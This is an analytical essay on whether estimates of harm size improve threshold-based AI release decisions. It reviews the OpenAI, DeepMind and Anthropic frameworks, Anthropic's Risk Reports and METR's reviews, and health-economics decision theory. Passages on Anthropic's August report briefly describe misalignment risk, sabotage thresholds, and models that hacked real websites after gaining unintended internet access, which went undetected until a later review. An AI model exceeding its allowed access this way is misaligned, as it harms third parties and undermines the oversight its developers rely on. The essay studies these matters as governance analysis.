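# Whether Estimates of the Size of Harm Improve Release Decisions Governed by Thresholds

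## The release decision, its expected value and the kinds of threshold

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when and under what conditions to make an AI model available. The developer can keep the model for internal use, open it to a small group of vetted users, offer it to the public through its own servers, or publish the weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can download and run. The developer's control varies widely among these options. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that users can copy a model with downloadable weights, retrain it and remove its safety features. Much of the difficulty comes from abilities that have both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, the biological skill that speeds up drug discovery may also help someone build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include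 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that more than a dozen developers have published frameworks stating in advance which findings about a model will trigger safeguards or delay its release.

Suppose a developer releases a model whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. The developer needs only a yes or a no from the calculation. Once it is clear which is larger, whether the harm would come to $2 billion or $20 billion seems not to matter. Decision analysts make this claim more generally. Reidar Bratvold and Steve Begg, two professors of petroleum engineering, write in *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?* that a good decision requires knowing "which alternative is the best—not its value per se". Release frameworks appear consistent with this claim, since most of them base decisions on what a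 model can do and few require a figure for the harm. What use, then, is an estimate of how large the harm would be?

### Expected net benefit and the break-even point

The expected net benefit of an option is the sum of its possible benefits minus the sum of its possible harms, with each benefit and harm multiplied by its probability. The sign is whether the result is positive or negative.

Severity is how large a harm would be if it occurred, for example in deaths or dollars, regardless of its probability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, use severity to define catastrophic risk, with a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Expected harm is severity multiplied by probability, summed over the ways harm can occur, and it can rank dangers in a different order. For example, an outbreak that would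 kill 10,000 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening has an expected harm of 0.1 deaths, while an industrial accident that would kill five people and has a 1 in 10 chance has an expected harm of 0.5 deaths. A magnitude estimate is a numerical estimate, usually a range, of either severity or expected harm, so it needs to be labeled as one or the other.

Anterola and colleagues split the expected harm from criminals misusing a model into the number of attempts a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. Suppose a model raises the yearly attempts at a type of fraud from 800 to 1,000 and the success rate from 1% to 2%, with $1 million lost each time it succeeds. Expected harm rises from $8 million to $20 million a year. If the starting figures already count what criminals can do with other available models and tools, the $12 million difference is the model's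 marginal risk, the harm that its release adds.

Subtracting harms from benefits also requires a common unit, which is awkward when some of the harms are deaths. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes how US agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death. If people will each pay at most $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one death on average, and agencies use a figure of about that size. Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews regulations, accepts that willingness to pay can be a poor measure of how much a policy improves people's lives.

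Now take a release that brings a certain benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of a harm of size H. Withholding the model brings 0. H covers only the harm that the release adds. The expected net benefit of releasing is

100 − 0.1H

which equals zero when H is 1,000. That is the break-even point, the size of harm at which the expected net benefit is zero. Below it the developer does better to release, and above it to withhold. If one unit stands for a million dollars, the break-even harm is $1 billion, or about 111 deaths at $9 million each.

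Sunstein recommends reasoning from the break-even point when regulators cannot put a number on some benefit or cost. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation finalised a rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. It estimated the cost at $546 million to $620 million and the benefits it could quantify at only $265 million to $396 million, a shortfall of at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. The department went ahead because of benefits it had not priced: sparing parents the lifelong anguish of running over their own child, protecting disabled and old people, who are in particular danger, and making parking easier. Nobody could say what these benefits were worth, but it was easier to judge whether they were worth more than $200 million. A developer can treat harm in the same way. In the example, it does not have to know whether H is 3,000 or 30,000, because both are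 well above 1,000.

### The sign of an outcome and the sign of an expectation

Before a release, whether the benefits outweigh the harms is a question about expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. After the release, the harm has either happened or not, and the question is about the actual outcome. The expected and actual net benefits often have different signs, as the running example shows for four sizes of harm.

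| Size of harm (H) | Net outcome if no harm occurs (90%) | Net outcome if harm occurs (10%) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +100 | +50 | +95 |
| 500 | +100 | −400 | +50 |
| 1,000 | +100 | −900 | 0 |
| 5,000 | +100 | −4,900 | −400 |

With a 10% chance of harm, releasing is the better choice when H is 500 and the worse choice when H is 5,000, although nine releases in ten cause no harm in either case. A developer who made ten releases with H at 5,000, each with an independent 10% risk, would have about a 35% chance of seeing no harm, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence that the releases were wise.

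Decision analysts have long distinguished the quality of a decision from the quality of its outcome. In Bratvold and Begg's example, an oil company makes a sound decision to drill and hits a dry hole. Poker players have a disparaging word, "resulting", for judging a play by how the hand came out, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026). Most people still judge decisions this way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described to subjects decisions that others had made under uncertainty, along with the results, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated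 it with 692. Participants rated a medical decision higher when told it had turned out well than when told it had failed, by between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, a large gap for a psychology experiment. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations.

The argument over magnitude estimates often confuses the sign of a release's expected value with the sign of its outcome. People looking back can usually tell whether a release did more good than harm without measuring either. Before the release, a developer who only needs to know whether to expect more good than harm still has to work that out from a sum that includes H, the size of the harm.

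### When learning more is worth the trouble

How precisely the developer needs to know H depends on the value of information, which is how much better the best choice can be expected to turn out if the decision maker learns something before choosing. *Value-of-Information*, a Stanford teaching slide, adds that free information cannot make anyone worse off and that information has no value to a person whose decision it will not change.

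Bratvold and Begg illustrate the second rule with a well that has an 80% chance of being worth $10 million after drilling costs and a 20% chance of being worth $100 million. The company should drill in either case, so further study could not change the choice, even though the uncertainty is large. The developer in the running example is in the same position if it is confident that H lies between 200 and 700, because it would release the model anywhere in that range. A range of 200 to 5,000 includes the break-even point, so a better estimate could reverse the decision, though it might still not be worth having if the study would take a year. As an exception, Bratvold and Begg allow that an estimate with no bearing on today's choice can be worthwhile if it improves a later one, which matters for a company making one release after another.

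### Thresholds on compute, capability and risk

Most release frameworks use thresholds instead of this calculation. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a predefined point above which people deem additional safeguards necessary. Frameworks differ in which quantity they set the threshold on.

A training compute threshold is a limit on the amount of computing used to train a model. For example, any model trained with more than a set number of operations might get extra testing before release. Compute is easy to measure and has so far risen along with ability. It is still a rough stand-in for danger, because better algorithms can produce a high-risk model with less compute than people once thought necessary, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out.

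A capability threshold is a described or measured ability that triggers safeguards or blocks release, for example, "A model that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen stays unreleased until safeguards are in place." Schuett and colleagues warn that some practitioners use the term for the ability alone, while others include the safeguards that would be adequate for it. Schuett and colleagues reserve the term "red line" for abilities that would be unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

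A risk threshold limits either the probability of a given harm or the expected harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, contains a template with the figures left blank. Filled in with invented numbers, it might read: "Release must not raise the chance of cybercriminals using the model to cause $1 billion of damage by more than one percentage point." Aviation regulators already limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have long records of how aircraft fail. AI developers have little such history. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as one reason capability thresholds have become the most common kind, even though risk thresholds have the most direct link to what happens to society.

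Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. The respondents generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, and that training compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk. They were divided on how to set and justify particular thresholds.

None of these definitions includes the benefit of release, which is 100 in the running example. A developer that capped expected harm at 50 would withhold the model once H passed 500, although the expected net benefit of releasing it stays positive up to 1,000. A capability threshold also omits H, at least on its face, though whoever set it may well have had some size of harm in mind.

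### Four views and the questions between them

There are roughly four views on whether estimating the size of harm helps. The first is that only the sign of the expected value matters, so a magnitude estimate adds nothing once the developer knows which option is better. The second is that the sign depends on the sizes, so nobody can tell whether 100 − 0.1H is positive without some idea of H. The third is that fixed thresholds should decide, and the fourth is that developers should keep thresholds but write them as limits on expected harm.

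They disagree on three questions. The first is whether release is a yes-or-no choice. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that existing frameworks determine whether to deploy a model but not how, including whether defenders against cyberattack should get it first. The second is how accurately anyone can estimate the harm. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. The third is whether people and groups choose better when given an estimate of the harm's size, or only feel surer of the choice they were going to make.

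## How AI developers' frameworks use thresholds and estimates of harm

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a framework that sets out which model abilities call for stronger safeguards. All three chose their thresholds with some size of harm in mind, and OpenAI and Anthropic give a rough idea of it. None promises to estimate a model's harm in deaths or dollars before releasing it. Anthropic comes closest. Since February 2026 it has published reports that weigh its models' risks against their benefits. The August report defines risk as expected harm but gives the result in words such as "low".

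### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only abilities that could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. On these grounds, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It also considers whether a danger is "net new", meaning that people could not do the same harm at the same scale or cost without frontier AI.

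OpenAI's framework sets two levels for each kind of ability. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. For cyberattacks, a High model could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, while a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards on a High model before release, and on a Critical model during development too, because a Critical model could be dangerous even before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

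OpenAI uses its dollar figure to choose which abilities to track. Expected harm depends on severity and probability, and the figure sets only a minimum severity. In the earlier example, a release brings a benefit worth $100 million. If the possible harm is $200 billion, the release breaks even when the chance of that harm is 1 in 2,000. The Safety Advisory Group does not have to say whether a model's chance of causing harm is above or below such a break-even point.

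OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a High model without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm first that real-world risks have changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Its thresholds are "critical capability levels", abilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The company runs early-warning tests designed to raise an alarm before a model reaches one of these levels. Once a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that they have made the risk acceptably low. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

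Several of these levels depend on whether a model would give enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The phrase has most of the parts of a harm calculation, since "additional" limits it to marginal risk and "expected" brings in probability. But Google DeepMind attaches no figure to "severe", and it is unclear whether the word describes the size of the event or the expected harm. The outbreak in the earlier example is severe in scale, with 10,000 deaths, but its expected harm is only 0.1 deaths. A reviewer could place a model that added such a risk on either side of the threshold, depending on the reading.

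### Anthropic's change from fixed requirements to Risk Reports

Anthropic made a firmer promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company defined levels of capability and, for each one, a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. It promised to pause development and release if it could not put the next set in place in time. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead asked its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It kept its commitment not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards.

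Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The old policy aimed to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. But the risk to society depends on all developers, and if the careful ones paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

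The company has revised the policy four more times since. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on December 2. It keeps four capability thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can substitute for the few experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to plausibly sabotage the organizations using them, and the fourth covers systems that can automate research or dramatically accelerate it. A footnote to the second threshold specifies a size of harm by referring to weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse.

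For each threshold, Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and to suggest to policymakers how to detect such threats early. The company says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. But it promises to delay development and release where necessary if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot yet show that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

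Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. For each danger, the report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. It must also include a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether the benefits of release justify the risks. The policy does not prescribe a unit for measuring either the risks or the benefits.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about release. If they rely heavily on the argument that the marginal risk from Anthropic's models is small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must also approve the report.

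### The February report and METR's objection

Anthropic said when it introduced version 3 that the Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), gives its overall ratings in words. It rates the risk from automated research as "very low" and the risks from sabotage by AI and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from novel weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty.

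Estimates of the size of harm appear in the frameworks' reasoning, mostly as ratios. In a footnote on why it treats sabotage as a priority, Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raised the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. A company can use such a ratio to rank two dangers without knowing the size of either, but to weigh a danger against a benefit, it also needs at least a rough estimate of the danger's absolute size.

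The February report states its conclusion about benefits in one sentence. Anthropic believes that, because the risks are low, its work so far passes "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. These include deploying AI where it does particular good, making safer practices workable for the industry, and informing the public about AI. Many of the benefits come from Anthropic's position as a leading developer, so they are hard to attribute to any one release.

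Most people would call both a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe very low, but the difference can determine whether a model's expected harm exceeds its benefit. As an invented example, suppose a model might contribute to a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $9 million a death, the harm comes to $9 trillion. A 1-in-100,000 chance of it is an expected harm of $90 million, slightly less than the $100 million benefit in the running example. A 1-in-10,000 chance is an expected harm of $900 million, nine times the benefit.

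In May, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its rating of the risk from automated research as very low. The rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR (2026) found significant problems in how Anthropic interpreted its results on the use of the model and in the rigor of the overall argument. A reviewer can raise such objections without proposing a different rating. They also apply to estimates of harm, because a number drawn from the same 16 people would have been no better founded.

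### How the August report breaks down the risk

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more formal. Its section on misalignment, meaning AI behavior that conflicts with what its developers intend or with ethics, defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic divides this into several kinds of misalignment and writes each as a product:

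risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

For example, if there is a 1% chance of a failure that would kill 10,000 people, and safeguards prevent 80% of the harm, the expected harm is 20 deaths. Anthropic fills in the formula with verbal judgments.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Will safeguards limit a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
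| Known to the company | Likely to exist, by definition; expected harm low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present across many situations | Very unlikely to exist; no separate rating of the harm | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and present only in certain situations | Expected harm low | Likely |

Nobody can multiply the entries in this table, but critics can use them to see which factor to dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the second row in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition. Mowshowitz argues that if misalignment ran through a model's behavior and nobody knew about it, the company would by definition have failed to detect it, so it would probably not have limited the harm either. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but does not know how anyone would do the calculation or use the result.

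Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz describes an evaluation that gave Anthropic's models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. The models hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company found out only through a large retrospective review, begun after similar trouble at OpenAI. These failures matter to the rating because much of the argument for low risk assumes that Anthropic would notice if its models behaved badly.

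Even so, Anthropic did not conclude that a particular factor had grown. It wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could hardly have chosen "very low" anyway, because it separately rates the risk from misalignment that someone deliberately engineers as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz would have been inclined to say "medium", and knows of no strict definition that separates the three ratings.

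Other documents from the same year show that these risk ratings are only loosely tied to anything measurable. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In June, the company corrected the summary of a system card, the document it publishes with a new model, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. In the August report, Anthropic also became less confident in one of its February verdicts. The filters that block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts, and Anthropic decided that a risk it had called "very low" in February had in fact been "low".

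Outside review of the August report has been uneven. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much wider access to the company's data for the section on automated research.

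### Two thresholds at work

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because, as Axios reports, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. This is a demanding way to apply a threshold, since the release of a model that lacks those capabilities may still be delayed until tests are good enough to show that it lacks them. How much is lost by waiting depends on the benefits of release, which do not affect whether a model is classified as Critical. How much the delay protects people depends on the damage that a model with such capabilities would do. OpenAI had already addressed the size of that damage in general terms when it defined severe harm, so it could act on Astra without a new estimate.

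Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it contains a number, though the number measures progress rather than harm. A model can cross the threshold by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic considers the second condition met if it observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would otherwise see, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one, so if progress at the normal rate multiplied the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

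Anthropic has had difficulty measuring either route. For the first, it tests how often a model can find the root cause of problems that its staff have already solved. Its internal "Model 2" scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks 85% would indicate a full substitute for its researchers. For the second, Anthropic said in the public version of its August report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which the company called it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

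The difference between 1.97 and 2 has almost no effect on how dangerous the models are, but it can determine whether Anthropic has met its threshold and therefore whether certain obligations apply. A Risk Report that covers a model past this threshold must go to an outside reviewer if the public version leaves out important information. The threshold also determines which models come under the company's promises to delay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

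Anthropic describes the threshold as a possible early warning of a runaway process in which AI research accelerates itself and multiplies the effective scale of training by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. The August report gives no agreed probability for the harms that might follow, because the company's staff had not reached a consensus. In this case Anthropic defined a threshold without agreeing on an estimate of expected harm.

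On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

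The filing shows that a threshold can depend on a forecast, much as an expected-value calculation does. This makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because a forecast rests on internal data and judgment, unlike a test result, which anyone able to run the test can obtain. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

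Later that month Anthropic went further than changing its reporting. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed probability of disaster and argues that developers' actions can change the size of the risks.

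### Catastrophic risk in American and European rules

According to GovAI, company frameworks like these served as a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 sets a severity threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The threshold applies only if there is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to that harm. The model's contribution must come from giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime, such as murder or theft, if a person did it.

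The minimum damage in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk is at least a hundred times lower than in OpenAI's. The California definition sets no numerical probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The law does not forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to identify such risks, and they choose the thresholds themselves. Anthropic addresses the statutory definition in a separate compliance document. Its Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in what Anthropic calls the plain meaning of the term, for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilization of global systems.

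New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, and barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Deciding whether a risk was unreasonable would have required judgment, but that decision would have directly determined whether a developer could release the model. Lawmakers later dropped the ban and amended the act to follow California's approach, including its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

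The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily use to show they comply with the AI Act, ties release decisions more closely to risk. Signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, must set criteria in advance for when a systemic risk is acceptable. For the main dangers, they define risk tiers by what a model can do, and they may add risk estimates or other measures. They must leave a safety margin for error and may go ahead with a model only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they must take further steps, such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it.

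The signatories must also estimate how probable and how severe each harm is, but the code lets them choose the form. Its examples include a single verbal score, such as "moderate", and a matrix that combines ranges of probability in percent with ranges of damage in euros. Either form meets the requirement, but the matrix would also give a company most of what it needs to calculate expected harm.

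## The view that only the sign matters

On the view that only the sign matters, ratings such as "low" and "very low" are usually precise enough for a release decision. Members of a safety committee can disagree widely about the size of a harm and still agree to release the model, provided all their estimates are below the threshold. The view rests on a theorem about the value of information, and health economists have argued for a similar view since the 1990s.

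### When an estimate is worth nothing

De Lara and Gossner (2022), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, prove an exact version of the rule on the Stanford slide, that information has no value to a person whose decision it will not change. They show that information is worth nothing if the option the person would choose now will still be the best, or tied for best, whatever the person learns. They also prove the converse, that information has some value if there is any chance of learning something that would make that option worse than another.

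Their example has four options with different payoffs, which can be illustrated by a market trader deciding what to sell. The trader can earn 2 in any weather by selling bread, or nothing by staying at home. Ice cream earns 3 if it is dry and nothing if it rains, while umbrellas earn 2.5 if it rains and nothing if it is dry. With a 50% chance of rain, bread is the best choice, because ice cream earns 1.5 on average and umbrellas 1.25. Bread remains the best choice while the chance of rain is between a third and four fifths. A forecast that will move the chance to either 40% or 60% is therefore worth nothing, because the trader would sell bread either way, despite knowing more about the weather. A forecast that is equally likely to move it to 10% or 90% is worth 0.475, because the trader would switch to ice cream or umbrellas and earn 2.475 on average instead of 2.

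In the running example, a release brings a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of a harm of size H, and it breaks even when H is 1,000. Suppose the developer is sure that H is between 100 and 300. The expected net benefit is then between 70 and 90, so releasing is right across the whole range. A study that narrowed the range to between 190 and 210 would be worth nothing because it wouldn't change the decision. The estimates of the benefit and the chance of harm can be rough too. Even with H at 300, the chance of harm would have to exceed one in three, or the benefit fall below 30, before withholding became the better choice.

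The developer also does not need an accurate estimate to find out that it is in this position. It can make pessimistic assumptions at every step, and if the answer is still only 300, the true figure is probably lower and the case for release is stronger. Such an upper limit is often much easier to defend than a best guess.

### Claxton on adopting medical treatments

Health services face a similar choice when a trial suggests but does not establish that a new treatment is better. By convention, a result is statistically significant if equal treatments would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) argued against basing decisions on this test. Dakin and Wordsworth's *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited* summarizes Claxton's argument that a health service should adopt the treatment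 with the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant.

*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance*, a blog post about Claxton's paper, explains the reasoning. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance* defines the net benefit of switching treatments as

K × extra health − extra cost

where K is what the health service will pay for one more unit of health. Doctors have to give patients something in the meantime, so keeping the old treatment until the evidence improves is also a decision. Patients lose as much from an inferior old treatment as from an inferior new one, and it makes no difference which of the two happens to be in use already.

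Dakin and Wordsworth apply Claxton's rule to a Scottish trial of treatments for unexplained infertility in 580 couples. Artificial insemination cost more than waiting and led to six more live births per 100 women, but the difference in births was not statistically significant. Insemination cost £5,604 per extra birth, and survey estimates of the value of a birth are £10,000 or more. At £10,000, the expected net benefit of insemination is about £26,000 per 100 women, so the rule favors it. An analyst who treated the difference in births as zero would instead recommend waiting because it was cheaper.

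Claxton's argument supports only part of the sign-only view. The rule does not require a particular level of confidence, but the analyst still had to estimate the number of extra births and their cost to determine which option was better.

A stricter or looser significance test would not solve the problem. *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (Gelman, 2024) shows that no significance threshold can reproduce a rule based on costs and benefits. For example, an innovation might cost 10 and belong to a group whose benefits average zero with a standard deviation of 20. A decision maker who weighs the expected benefit against the cost should discount a noisy measurement, because much of a large result may be luck. A measured benefit of just over 10 justifies adoption if the standard error is 1, but the measured benefit must exceed 20 if the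 standard error is 20. The usual significance test requires about 2 in the first case and 39 in the second. A decision maker using that test would adopt the innovation after a precise measurement of 3, which is well below its cost, and reject it after a noisy measurement of 30, which is high enough to justify adoption.

### Claxton's second question

Claxton holds that uncertainty does matter to a separate question, whether to gather more evidence. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on medical prediction models, illustrates the difference with a statistician choosing between two bus routes. The statistician should take the bus that looks better on the data so far, but may also want to record more journey times before the next trip. In the infertility trial, insemination was the better choice on the available evidence, but Dakin and Wordsworth estimate that removing all the uncertainty would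 have been worth up to £11.4 million to British patients over ten years.

Claxton, Griffin and colleagues (2013), in *Expected health benefits of additional evidence*, trace how this value fell during the trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. At each stage they simulated many possible true effects of the drug, given the evidence at the time. In the simulations where the drug was harmful, they counted the deaths that giving it would have caused in Britain, then averaged these over all the simulations. The average is the most lives that further research could be expected to save in a year.

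| Latest trial | Chance that the drug reduces deaths | Most that further research could save (deaths a year) |
|---|---|---|
| First European trial, 1969 | 69% | 6,264 |
| NHLBI SMIT, 1974 | 91% | 306 |
| Third European trial, 1979 | 98% | 27 |

Giving streptokinase was the best choice at all three points. Between 1969 and 1974 the chance that this was a mistake fell by about two thirds, but the value of more research fell by 95%, because large mistakes had become especially unlikely. Researchers nevertheless ran ten more trials after 1979, including one with more than 17,000 patients. Some of these also helped doctors choose among other treatments. But on the question of whether to use streptokinase at all, Claxton and colleagues calculate that the next trial would lead to more deaths, among patients who did not get the drug, than it could be expected to prevent in a year.

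Later work at the University of York, where Claxton is based, adds an exception to the advice to adopt the better option at once. According to *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions*, approval should sometimes wait if widespread use would make valuable research harder or commit money that nobody can recover. Dakin and Wordsworth describe a possible case, a trial of nasal steroids for children with glue ear. The steroids cost £347 per extra child cured, which looks cheap, but the chance that they cured more children than a placebo was at most 65%. When the researchers measured quality of life instead of cures, the placebo did better. The exception matters for AI because a developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

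### Getting on the right side of a cut-off

In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) argue that decision makers often need something other than an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average), which statisticians usually prefer. A shop might offer a discount to customers who will spend enough extra to cover its cost. The shop has to put each customer on the right side of that cut-off, but it loses nothing by greatly overestimating the effect on a customer who should get the discount anyway.

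The two researchers later supplied the mathematics in *Observational vs. Experimental Data When Making Automated Decisions Using Machine Learning* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2025). If estimates follow a normal distribution, the chance of a wrong decision is

Φ(−d/s)

where d is how far the average estimate lies on the correct side of the cut-off, s is the standard deviation of the estimates, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Bias that increases d makes mistakes rarer, although it makes the estimate less accurate.

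In the running example, where the cut-off is 1,000, two methods of estimating H could both have a standard deviation of 400, with one right on average and the other overestimating H by an average of 600.

| True H | Right choice | Chance of a wrong choice, unbiased method | Chance of a wrong choice, method that overestimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | Withhold | 31% | 2% |
| 800 | Release | 31% | 84% |

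When H is 1,200, the biased method has a typical error of about 720, compared with 400 for the unbiased one, yet it leads to far fewer wrong decisions. When H is 800, the biased method leads to the wrong decision most of the time. Bias therefore helps if it pushes toward the right choice, but the developer can't be sure that it does without already knowing the right choice. Choices near the break-even point are the easiest to get wrong, but they also have the least at stake. The mistakes in this example are therefore fairly small. Releasing the model when H is 1,200 has an expected net loss of 20, and withholding it when H is 800 gives up an expected gain of 20.

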